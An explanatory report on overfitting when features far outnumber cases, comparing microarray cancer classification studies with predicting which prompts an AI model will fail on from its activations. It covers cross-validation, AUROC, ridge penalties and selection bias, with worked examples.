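# Overfitting with many features and few cases: gene-expression class prediction and forecasts of which prompts an AI model will fail on

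## Two prediction problems with many features and few labelled cases

Overfitting occurs when a prediction rule fits chance patterns in its training data and therefore does worse on new data than its training results suggest. The risk is greatest when researchers have thousands of measurements on each case but only a few dozen or a few hundred cases. Medical researchers faced this problem on a large scale from 1999 onwards, when they began to predict cancer diagnoses and outcomes from the activity of thousands of genes. Researchers who evaluate AI language models now face a similar problem when they try to forecast which prompts (questions or tasks given to a model) the model will fail on. They have thousands of numbers about each prompt but perhaps only a few hundred scored attempts.

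In both fields the data form a table. Each row is a case, such as a patient's tissue sample or a prompt. One column holds the label, which is the outcome to predict, and every other column holds a feature, which is a measured property of the case.

### Telling two leukaemias apart

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA, and the amount of that RNA is the gene's expression level. A microarray, a chip with fragments of known DNA fixed to its surface, measures thousands of expression levels at once. Technicians bathe the chip in genetic material from a tissue sample, matching strands bind to the fragments, and a scanner detects the resulting fluorescence (US National Human Genome Research Institute, *Microarray Technology*). If each spot on the chip stands for one gene, a simplification used in the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's *Microarray Experiment Overview*, one patient's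 sample becomes a row of thousands of numbers.

Class prediction means building a rule that assigns a new case to one of several predefined classes. Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, distinguishes it from class comparison, which looks for genes whose expression differs between known classes, and from class discovery, which looks for new groups. A gene's average expression can differ between two classes and still predict an individual patient's class poorly, so finding such genes does not guarantee a useful predictor.

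The best-known early example comes from Golub, Slonim and colleagues, in *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (1999). They worked on two acute leukaemias, lymphoblastic (ALL) and myeloid (AML), which look much alike but need different drugs. They began with 38 bone marrow samples, 27 of ALL and 11 of AML, and a chip with probes for 6,817 human genes. For each gene they computed

P = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁ + σ₂),

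where μ₁ and μ₂ are the gene's mean expression levels in the two classes, on a logarithmic scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A gene with a large positive or negative P separates the classes well. They kept the 50 best genes, half of them high in ALL and half high in AML. To classify a new sample, they gave each gene a "vote" equal to P × (x − b), where x is the gene's level in the new sample and b is the midpoint between the two class means. The class with the larger total won. If the winner's margin, as a share of all the votes, fell below 0.3, they called the sample uncertain.

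When they held out each of the 38 samples in turn, the method classified 36, all correctly, and left two uncertain. On 34 further samples it classified 29, again without error. The second result is more impressive because the new samples included blood as well as marrow, and some came from laboratories with different procedures. But the task was easy. Roughly 1,100 genes tracked the difference between ALL and AML more closely than chance would explain, and predictors using anywhere from 10 to 200 genes all got perfect scores. Golub and colleagues also tried the harder task of predicting who would respond to chemotherapy among 15 adults with AML. They found no accurate predictor, and noted that the small sample might be the reason.

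The two sets of samples total 72 cases, 47 of ALL and 25 of AML. Later researchers have tried many methods on them, commonly using the original 38 for training and 34 for testing. The public version has 7,129 columns, not 6,817, because it has one column per probe on the chip, according to Bioconductor's *golubEsets* (2010).

A second standard data set comes from *Broad patterns of gene expression revealed by clustering analysis*. Alon, Barka and colleagues (1999) used a chip to measure the expression of more than 6,500 genes in 40 colon tumours and 22 samples of normal colon tissue. The commonly used version keeps the 2,000 genes with the most reliable readings. According to Merk (2025), in *exprSet for Alon et al. (1999) colon cancer data*, the normal tissue came from the same patients as the tumours, so the 62 samples came from fewer than 62 people.

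A typical microarray study has 5,000 to 50,000 variables and 20 to 300 patients, according to *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers* (Boulesteix, Strobl and colleagues, 2008). Some classical statistical methods cannot be used on data of this shape. Fisher's linear discriminant, for example, requires the inverse of a matrix of covariances between genes, and no inverse exists once the genes outnumber the samples (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002, *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*). Analysts therefore select a few genes, compress them all into a few combinations, or use a method that penalises large weights. Researchers who study language models also use all three approaches.

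### Forecasting which prompts a model will fail on

To forecast which prompts an AI model will fail on, researchers treat each prompt as a case labelled pass or fail. The features can be simple properties of the text, such as its length or the words in it, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the text's meaning. They can also be hidden activations, the intermediate numbers that the tested model computes as it processes the prompt, or other models' results on the same prompt. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use other models' results in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*. They estimate each question's difficulty from many models' answers, then treat a model's chance of success as a function of the model's ability minus the question's difficulty.

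Activations provide the most features. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, had a small open model attempt 444 programming tasks and recorded whether the code passed its tests. The features were 2,560 activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model produced any output. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. Its features are 2,048 activations captured partway through the attempt.

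In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used forecasts of this kind to choose which of several models should receive each question. They matched the best single model on a mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a way of scoring the answers) at up to 70% lower cost. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. A label from one run is therefore a single draw from the prompt's failure probability. Lugoloobi and colleagues made 50 runs per prompt with their smaller models but could make only five with the largest.

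A computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers, but labelled cases are scarce when the questions need experts, the runs are long or the marking needs judgement. FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, has 338 problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Even carefully written problems can contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

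Agent runs vary widely in price. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, carried out 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. But these runs covered nine models on nine benchmarks, so many of them repeat a task with a different model and add no new prompt. PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce the findings of 20 machine-learning papers, is far more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one pass at about $9,500, or $475 per paper. Three hundred attempts at that price would cost more than $140,000 and include only 20 distinct tasks. Truong and colleagues estimate that marking a large benchmark can take hundreds of hours of human work, or cost thousands of dollars if a strong language model does it.

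### When whole models are the cases

Benchmark prediction swaps the rows and columns of the table. Each case is a model, each feature is its result on one question, and the label is its average score on the full benchmark. The aim is to estimate that average for a new model from a small subset of the questions. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, had results for 448 models from one public leaderboard and for 79 to 83 from another, but trained on only 15, 30 or 50 models at a time and tested on the rest. Benchmarks in this line of work have hundreds or thousands of questions, so the features again far outnumber the cases. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Chris Ding and Hanchuan Peng on selecting genes from microarray data as one source for their method of choosing questions.

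| Set-up | Case | Feature | Label | Typical counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-expression class prediction | Tissue sample | Expression level of one gene | Diagnosis or outcome | 20–300 cases, 5,000–50,000 features (Boulesteix and colleagues) |
| Failure forecasting | Prompt | Text property, embedding coordinate, activation or another model's result | Pass or fail | 444 cases, 2,560 features (Di Cicco) |
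| Benchmark prediction | Whole model | Result on one question | Score on the full benchmark | 15–50 training cases, hundreds to thousands of features (Bowyer and colleagues) |

### Cross-validation and AUROC

A rule with enough features can fit its training cases perfectly and still be useless for predicting new ones, so analysts have to test it on cases that were not used to train it. With only 60 or 300 cases, setting many aside for a test leaves few for training, so analysts usually use cross-validation. They divide the cases into equal parts, called folds, hold out one fold, train a rule on the rest and count its errors on the held-out fold. They repeat this until each fold has been held out once, and average the errors. Analysts commonly use ten folds.

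In an invented example, a model has passed ten prompts and failed ten others, and the only feature is the prompt's length in words. The rule sets a cut-off halfway between the average lengths of the passed and failed prompts, and predicts failure for any prompt longer than that. Each fold contains one passed and one failed prompt.

| Fold | Passed prompt held out (words) | Failed prompt held out (words) | Cut-off from the other 18 | Errors |
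|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 78.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 79.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 110 | 76.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 74.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 30 | 120 | 76.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 75 | 140 | 73.3 | 1 |
| 7 | 50 | 70 | 78.6 | 1 |
| 8 | 40 | 100 | 77.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 80 | 130 | 73.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 80 | 78.1 | 0 |

Five errors in 20 give a cross-validated error of 25%. If the analyst instead fits and tests the cut-off on all 20 prompts, it is 76.75 words and makes four errors, or 20%. The difference is the 75-word prompt in fold 6. When that fold is left out of the training data, the cut-off drops to 73.3 words and the prompt falls on the wrong side. Testing on the training data can understate the error only slightly with one feature, but by much more with thousands.

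The analyst fits one cut-off per fold, discards all ten, and then trains the rule for future prompts on all 20 cases. Simon stresses that the cross-validated figure therefore estimates the error of the whole procedure for building a rule, so every part of the procedure has to run again in each fold. Golub and colleagues did this with leave-one-out cross-validation, choosing their 50 genes afresh each time they held out a single sample. Ambroise and McLachlan prefer ten folds for microarray data, because leaving out one case at a time gives an estimate that is nearly unbiased but can vary a great deal.

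An error rate depends on where the analyst puts the cut-off. Much of the work on model failures therefore reports the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. For example, suppose a model fails on two of five prompts. The failures have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the successes have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure at 0.9 outranks all three successes and the failure at 0.4 outranks two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

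In Di Cicco's study, the activations reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. The advantage over simple text features is not always so large. For one of the coding models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested, activations scored 0.90 and a weighted count of the prompt's words scored 0.84. AUROC also does not depend on how common failures are, so an evaluator cannot infer from a high value alone what share of the flagged prompts will fail.

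### A running example

From here on, this report uses one invented example. An evaluator has 300 prompts, runs a model once on each, and records whether it passes or fails. The evaluator also saves 4,096 activations per prompt, a common width for open models of about eight billion parameters. The table holds about 1.2 million measurements and 300 labels. In ten-fold cross-validation, each rule is trained on 270 prompts and tested on the other 30. There are about 14 features per case, compared with about 6 in Di Cicco's study, 32 in the colon data and 99 in the leukaemia data. These ratios are only a rough guide to the risk of overfitting, because many genes rise and fall together, and so do many activations.

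The data in the two problems have a similar shape, but the same limits may not apply. An evaluator can rerun a prompt or write more prompts, whereas a doctor cannot replay the course of a patient's disease. But a patient's type of leukaemia stays the same from one test to the next, while a model's pass or fail on a prompt may change between runs. Some of the trouble in gene-expression research came from arithmetic that holds for any table with far more columns than rows, and some came from biology and laboratory practice. Which of the limits found in that research also apply to forecasts of a model's failures?

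## How a predictor fits noise when features outnumber cases

At least one of these limits must hold in both fields, because it comes from geometry, not biology. When a dataset has more features than cases, a simple weighted sum of the features can reproduce any set of labels, even labels assigned by coin toss.

### Why a perfect fit carries no information

Suppose an evaluator measures two features on each of three prompts and plots the prompts as points on a sheet of paper. Unless the points lie on one line, a straight line can separate the passes from the failures, whichever prompts passed. With four prompts, no straight line can do this if the points form a square with passes at two opposite corners and failures at the other two. But if a third feature lifts one corner off the paper, a plane can separate the passes from the failures, whichever prompts passed.

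The same thing happens in higher dimensions. A linear rule with p features has p weights and a constant b, and it fits all n cases exactly if

b + w₁xᵢ₁ + … + wₚxᵢₚ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n,

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for case i, and yᵢ is +1 for a failure and −1 for a pass. These are n equations in p + 1 unknowns. If n is at most p + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), a solution exists for every choice of labels. Thomas Cover, in a 1965 paper on this geometry, also counted the labellings that a plane can produce when there are more cases than that. The share falls to exactly one half when n = 2(p + 1). With 300 prompts, then, 299 features guarantee a perfect fit to any labels, and 149 are enough to fit half of all possible labellings. The evaluator in the running example has 4,096.

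A predictor cannot fit the data perfectly if two rows have the same features but different labels. This can happen when an evaluator runs one prompt twice and records activations before the model starts to answer. It is very unlikely when the evaluator runs each prompt only once.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, note that resubstitution error is usually zero when samples are few. The evaluator would also get zero error after randomly shuffling the pass and fail labels, so zero error is not evidence that activations predict failure.

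### The largest correlation that chance produces

An analyst might hope to avoid the problem by keeping only the few features that track the label best. But among thousands of unrelated features, some will track it by luck. Over n cases, the correlation between an unrelated feature and the label scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of p independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln p). Multiplying the two gives the largest correlation to expect from chance:

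r_max ≈ √(2 ln p / n).

For 40 patients and 6,000 genes, the size of the data sets that Varma and Simon simulated, the formula gives √(2 × 8.70 / 40), or about 0.66. For 200 prompts and 4,096 activations, it gives about 0.29. The formula slightly overestimates both values, as the exact distribution of a correlation coefficient gives typical maxima of about 0.57 and 0.26. For the 300 prompts of the running example, the formula gives 0.24 and the exact distribution gives 0.22.

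The number of cases matters far more here than the number of features, because p appears only inside a logarithm. If the evaluator with 200 prompts saves ten layers of activations instead of one, the formula's result rises only from 0.29 to 0.33. Cutting the prompts to 50 doubles the result. For the same reason, correlation among the activations offers little protection. Even if the 4,096 activations behave like only 400 independent features, the result is still 0.24.

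How much harm this does depends on how strong the real correlations are. Suppose one gene has a true correlation of 0.4 with the outcome. Among 40 patients, about 60 of 6,000 irrelevant genes will appear to correlate with it at least as strongly. Among 300 prompts, an activation with a correlation of 0.4 would have a stronger correlation than any irrelevant activation, but nearly 40 irrelevant activations would do at least as well as one with a correlation of 0.15. A score that sums those irrelevant activations, with signs chosen to match the labels, would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the labels of the 300 training prompts and none with the labels of new ones.

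How well a real feature stands out from noise depends roughly on the number of cases times the square of its correlation, which is 6.4 for the gene and 6.8 for the weak activation. A feature with half the correlation therefore needs four times as many cases. Simon recommends selecting genes because the few informative ones can otherwise be lost among far more noise genes. With few cases and weak signals, though, most of the selected genes will be noise.

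### Trading fit for stability

Another remedy keeps the features but penalises large weights. Ridge regression chooses b and the weights to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ².

The first sum measures how badly the rule fits the training cases, and the second measures the size of the weights. The analyst sets λ. If λ is zero and features outnumber cases, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training cases perfectly. If λ is very large, the weights shrink almost to zero and the rule predicts roughly the same average for every case. With λ in between, the rule fits the training cases less well than it does at zero, but its weights change less when a few of those cases change.

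Ridge shrinks fitted effects most in the directions in which the cases vary least. If the squared distances of the cases from their centre, measured along one direction, add up to d², ridge multiplies the fitted effect in that direction by d²/(d² + λ). With the penalty λ set to 100, a direction with d² = 900 keeps 90% of its effect and one with d² = 10 keeps 9%. Fitting random labels exactly usually takes large weights along directions in which the cases vary little, so ridge removes much of the fitted noise. It would also remove much of any real signal in those directions.

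The lasso replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values, Σⱼ |wⱼ|. This sets many weights to exactly zero, so the lasso selects features as it fits. It suits problems in which a few features carry most of the signal.

Robert Tibshirani and colleagues designed a related method, shrunken centroids, for gene-expression data. As Varma and Simon describe it, the method represents each class by its average expression profile and pulls that profile towards the average of all samples. For each gene, d is the distance between the class average and the overall average, in units based on the gene's variation within classes. The method subtracts a fixed amount Δ from the size of d, and sets d to zero if its size was below Δ. With Δ = 1, a d of 2.5 becomes 1.5, and a gene with a d of 0.7 drops out. The method assigns a new sample to the class with the nearer shrunken profile.

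Language-model researchers routinely use the ridge penalty when they train a probe, a small predictor (usually linear) whose features are a model's activations. The exact value of λ may not matter much. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probe AUROC was stable for λ from 10 to 10,000 and fell modestly at 1 and 100,000.

### When overfitting does no harm

Very large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, mislabelled examples included, and still predict well, which seems to conflict with all this. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a linear rule can do the same. They studied the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the training data exactly. The ridge solution approaches this same set as λ approaches zero.

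Their answer depends on how the features vary. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its successive directions, from the longest to the thinnest. After setting aside the k longest directions, they measure how widely the remaining variance is spread, in two ways:

rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ vᵢ) / vₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ vᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ vᵢ².

If q directions remain and all have equal variance, both measures equal q. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant multiple of n. Overfitting is benign when r₀/n, k*/n and n/R at k* are all close to zero. Most of the variance must therefore lie in a few directions, so that n cases are enough to find the signal there. There must also be far more than n low-variance directions, with similar variances. Label noise then spreads so thinly over these directions that it barely affects predictions on new cases.

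The table applies these conditions to four invented patterns of variance, with 4,096 features and 300 cases. Bartlett and colleagues do not specify the constant in the definition of k*, and the table uses 1.

| Pattern of variances | r₀/n | k*/n | n/R at k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten directions with variance 1, the other 4,086 with variance 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| All directions equal | 13.7 | 0 | 0.07 |
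| Variance of direction i is 1/i | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance of direction i is 1/i² | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

Only the first pattern comes close to meeting all three conditions, so a few hundred labelled prompts can meet them only if the activations have a few dominant directions and many others with small, nearly equal variances. Activations that are correlated to varying degrees seem more likely to have variances that fall steadily, as in the last two patterns, though this is a guess. An evaluator can check this without labels by recording activations on many thousands of prompts and computing the variances.

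The theorem also covers only squared error, and it assumes that the data's components along its different directions are statistically independent, which may not hold for activations. Bartlett and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to deep networks. Later work, such as *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), covers rules that minimise other measures of the size of the weights, but it still requires large effective ranks of this kind. A harmless perfect fit and a harmful one both have zero training error, so the evaluator still needs held-out cases to tell them apart.

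### What more cases buy

A larger training set lowers chance correlations, but how much that improves prediction depends on how much signal the data contain. Popovici, Chen and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effect of training sample size and classification difficulty*, using 230 breast cancers from MAQC-II, a project that examined how researchers build and validate microarray predictors. They trained predictors on the first 130 tumours and validated them on the next 100.

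They tried to predict three things from the same data. The easiest was whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors (ER), because ER-positive and ER-negative cancers differ in the activity of many genes. A harder one was whether chemotherapy before surgery would remove all the invasive cancer, which is called a complete response. The hardest was complete response in ER-negative tumours alone. For each task, they combined five ways of choosing genes with eight kinds of classifier to make 40 predictors.

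| Question | Training cases | Features that separated the classes better than chance | AUROC of the 40 predictors on validation cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER status | 130 | 1,502 | 0.875–0.939 |
| Complete response, all tumours | 130 | 252 | 0.61–0.80 |
| Complete response, ER-negative tumours | 50 | 5 | 0.34–0.62 |

Scores depended much more on the question than on the method. Within each question, the uncertainty ranges of most predictors overlapped broadly, and simple linear rules were consistently among the best. The third question had both fewer training cases and a weaker signal, so the table alone does not show how much each affected its scores. But with 80 training cases each, the ER predictor scored 0.94 and the predictor of response in all tumours scored 0.65.

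Part of the signal for the second question probably came from ER status. Complete responses occurred in 54% of ER-negative cancers and only 7.5% of ER-positive ones, so a rule that recognised ER status could predict response fairly well. Restricting the question to ER-negative tumours removed this source of signal.

Popovici and colleagues then pooled all 230 tumours and drew learning curves, which plot a predictor's score against the size of its training set. They fitted

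AUROC = a + b/n,

where a is the level that the predictor would approach with unlimited cases, and b is negative if more cases help. The ER predictor levelled off at around 80 to 100 cases. The predictor of response in all tumours was still improving at 220. For ER-negative tumours, the score barely moved between 25 and 85 cases. Either there were too few cases to show a trend, or gene expression contains little information about response in those tumours. The data could not settle which.

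An evaluator with 300 prompts can draw the same kind of curve by training on 60, 120, 180 and 240 of them and testing on held-out prompts each time. If the curve is still rising at 240, more labels are probably worth buying. A flat curve near 0.5 is as ambiguous as the one for ER-negative tumours.

### Activation probes trained on few labels

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) is the largest study of how many labels a probe needs. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 open models, using between 32 and one million labels, for six tasks such as recognising false statements or harmful requests. To stop the probes from relying on telltale words, they built pairs of examples that differed only in the part that decided the label. The table gives the number of labels needed to reach two levels of AUROC on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns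 in training).

| Task | 7 billion, AUROC 0.80 | 7 billion, AUROC 0.90 | 72 billion, AUROC 0.80 | 72 billion, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 96 | 920 | 32 or fewer | 120 |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 8,200 | 34 | 1,300 |
| Sycophancy | 870 | 3,000 | 280 | 780 |
| Policy violation | 2,600 | 220,000 | 1,100 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 5,000 | Not reached | 540 | 20,000 |
| Truth | 6,200 | Not reached | 480 | 2,900 |

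With 300 labels on the smaller model, this probe would reach 0.80 on only two of the six tasks. The number of labels needed to reach 0.80 differs more than sixtyfold between tasks, although the model and the number of features are the same.

Wu and Wei summarise their curves with a formula for probe error, which they define as 1 − AUROC. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe with D labels,

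E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

E(N) is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and B is a constant fitted separately for each task and model family. The error starts at 0.5, the rate expected from guessing, and falls halfway to E(N) after B/√N labels. When the number of labels, D, is large, the gap between the error and E(N) shrinks in proportion to 1/D, as in the breast cancer curves.

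Larger models need fewer labels, even though they have more activations. On the truth task, the halfway point fell from about 8,200 labels for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to about 240 for the largest, while the number of activations per layer rose from 896 to 8,192. The extra features did little harm partly because, by the chance-correlation formula, that increase in p raises the largest chance correlation by only 15%. The signal also evidently became much easier to read. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, saw a similar but less regular trend in probes trained to recognise spam.

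The size of the probe matters more when labels are scarce. Wu and Wei's table is for a probe that reads every layer and has 100,352 weights on the 7-billion-parameter model, but they also tested one with 3,584 weights that reads a single layer at the last token. The halfway points on the truth task were about 2,100 labels for the large probe and 99 for the small one. By their fitted curves, with 300 labels the small probe would get about two-thirds of the way from guessing to its own best score, and the large probe about an eighth. The large probe overtakes the small one only with many more labels, about 9,100 on the 32-billion-parameter model.

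Some studies report much better scores from few labels. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that probes on six models reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labels, 0.87 to 0.93 with 225, and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900. Scores like these can come from a strong signal or from easy data. Wu and Wei found that a simple count of words predicted the labels in all 14 public safety data sets they examined, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. On half of them, their large probe scored at least 0.90 with 32 labels. An evaluator who gets a high score from a few dozen labels should therefore run a word-count baseline before attributing the score to the activations.

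Often only one of the two classes is scarce, as when a model rarely fails. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with probes that also used every available negative example (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers). With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These averages cover only the five best-scoring probes, and spam is an easy concept for a modern model. Still, they suggest that an evaluator with eight failures and 292 passes should train on all the passes, not just eight of them.

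Analysts can also try replacing the raw activations with better features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, which might reduce the number of labels needed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 data sets, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, much as Golub and colleagues had kept 50 genes, and trained a penalised linear probe on them.

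The new features gave no meaningful advantage at any training size. Probes that used them beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of the data sets. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined the features across all tokens of a prompt, the figure rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a similar improvement. Logistic regression on the raw activations was most often the best method when training data were plentiful. Selecting a few features can discard signal spread over many, and the probes that used the new features did improve when they were given more of them.

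Most of these labels describe a text, such as whether it is spam, and not whether the model will fail on it, so the numbers are only an indirect guide to forecasting failure. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, 2025) predicted failure directly, using linear probes trained on trivia questions in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did.

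Lugoloobi and colleagues compared linear probes with small neural networks trained on the same activations. The networks predicted success little or no better than the probes for ordinary answers, but for a 20-billion-parameter model set to reason at length, the network scored 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64. Someone evaluating reasoning models may therefore need a more flexible predictor, which has more ways to fit noise in the same 300 labels.

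## What goes wrong when held-out labels guide the choice of features or settings

Cross-validation normally reveals when a rule has only fitted noise. It fails if the analyst has already used the labels of the held-out cases, for example to decide which features to keep. The estimated error rate is then too low, which statisticians call selection bias. This bias can make a worthless predictor look excellent, and it can't be detected from the final error rate alone.

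### Two ways to cross-validate a short list of features

Suppose the evaluator in the running example wants a predictor that uses only 20 of the 4,096 activations. The evaluator could estimate the predictor's error in two ways.

| Step | Selection first, then cross-validation | Full cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rank all 4,096 features by their correlation with the labels of all 300 prompts, and keep the best 20 | Split the 300 prompts into ten folds and hold one out |
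| 2 | Split the 300 prompts into ten folds and hold one out | Rank all 4,096 features on the other 270 prompts, and keep the best 20 |
| 3 | Train a rule on the other 270 prompts, using the 20 features | Train a rule on the same 270 prompts, using those 20 features |
| 4 | Count the errors on the 30 held-out prompts | Count the errors on the 30 held-out prompts |
| 5 | Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other folds, with the same 20 features | Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other folds, with a new choice of 20 each time |
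| 6 | Average the errors | Average the errors |

Either way, the final predictor is built from all 300 prompts, and only the error estimate differs. In the left-hand column, every held-out prompt has already helped to choose the features, so a feature that matches that prompt's label by luck was more likely to be chosen.

Ambroise and McLachlan call the first procedure internal cross-validation and the second external. McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, give formulas for both. With one case held out at a time, and in slightly simplified notation, they are

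internal error = (1/n) Σⱼ [r(xⱼ; t₍ⱼ₎, s(t)) ≠ yⱼ]

external error = (1/n) Σⱼ [r(xⱼ; t₍ⱼ₎, s(t₍ⱼ₎)) ≠ yⱼ].

Here t is the full data set, t₍ⱼ₎ is the data set without case j, s(·) is the list of features chosen from the data in parentheses, and r is the trained rule's prediction for case j. Each square bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The only difference is whether the features are chosen from t or from t₍ⱼ₎.

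### Predicting coin flips

Simon describes a simulation that shows how much this matters. Each data set had 20 expression profiles of 6,000 genes, all drawn from the same random distribution. Ten profiles were arbitrarily labelled "class 1" and the other ten "class 2". No rule can do better than guessing on such data, so an unbiased estimate should be around ten errors in 20.

| Method of counting errors | Result |
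|---|---|
| Resubstitution | No errors in 98.2% of data sets, and never more than one |
| Cross-validation after choosing genes on all 20 profiles | No errors in 90.2% of data sets |
| Full cross-validation | Median of 11 errors, range 0 to 20 |

Cross-validating only the last step was therefore almost as misleading as not cross-validating at all. The median may be 11 rather than 10 because removing a profile shifts its class's average slightly away from it. The wide range is a separate problem, since even a properly cross-validated estimate can be very far off when it comes from a single set of 20 cases.

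To do the same calculation for the running example, suppose coin flips decide the 300 labels, giving 150 failures and 150 passes, and the 4,096 features are independent noise. Over 300 cases, chance correlations with the label have a standard deviation of 0.058. The 20 features most strongly correlated with the label, the top 0.5%, have correlations of at least 0.16 in absolute value, and about 0.18 on average.

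The evaluator now adds the 20 features together, reversing the sign of those with negative correlations. For one feature with correlation r, the gap between the average failure and the average pass, in standard deviations within a class, is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.364.

Adding k independent features multiplies the gap by k but the standard deviation only by √k. The combined score therefore separates the classes by

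D = √k × d = √20 × 0.364 ≈ 1.63.

If the scores are roughly normal and the cut-off lies halfway between the classes, then

accuracy = Φ(D/2) = Φ(0.81) ≈ 79%

AUROC = Φ(D/√2) = Φ(1.15) ≈ 0.87,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Cross-validating after the selection hardly changes these figures. Leaving out 30 prompts moves the cut-off a little, but the 20 features stay the same. On new prompts, the predictor would have an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5, and full cross-validation would report about that on average.

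A longer list makes the illusion stronger, because each extra feature contributes a little more luck.

| Features kept out of 4,096 | Apparent accuracy | Apparent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 79% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 93% | 0.98 |

Real activations are correlated, which reduces the effect. In an extreme case, the 4,096 activations might consist of about 400 groups of near-identical copies. The best 20 would then contain only about two distinct features, and the apparent accuracy would be about 60%. Using more prompts also reduces the effect. With 3,000 prompts and independent features, the apparent accuracy for the best 20 would again be about 60%.

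### The size of the bias in gene-expression studies

Real gene-expression data contain some signal, so the gap between the two estimates is usually smaller than in these simulations. Ambroise and McLachlan measured it on the colon and leukaemia data. They added genes one at a time, judging each addition by the leave-one-out error of Fisher's linear discriminant. On the colon data, the internal error fell to 6.5% with three genes, while external ten-fold cross-validation gave about 15%. On the leukaemia data, the internal error was zero with three genes and the external error was about 5%. The gap was smaller there because the two leukaemias are easier to tell apart.

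Both low figures agreed with results that Xiong and colleagues had already published. They had also trained and tested their rules on 200 random splits of the samples, but only after choosing the genes using all the samples. Splitting the data at that point did not help, because the test cases in every split had already influenced the choice of genes.

The best-known case is a 2002 breast cancer study in which Laura van 't Veer and colleagues looked for genes that would predict whether a tumour would spread within five years. Of their 78 patients, 34 developed metastases and 44 did not. When they selected genes outside the cross-validation, their predictor misclassified 12 of the 44 disease-free patients, or 27%. With full cross-validation, it misclassified 18, or 41%. According to Simon, the 41% figure appeared only in supplementary results on a website, and the 27% figure received more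 attention.

McLachlan and colleagues reanalysed the same 78 tumours with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They started with 5,422 genes, then repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights and refitted the classifier.

| Genes kept | Internal error | External error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 29% |
| 64 | 10% | 33% |
| 512 | 15% | 31% |
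| 5,422 (all) | 37% | 37% |

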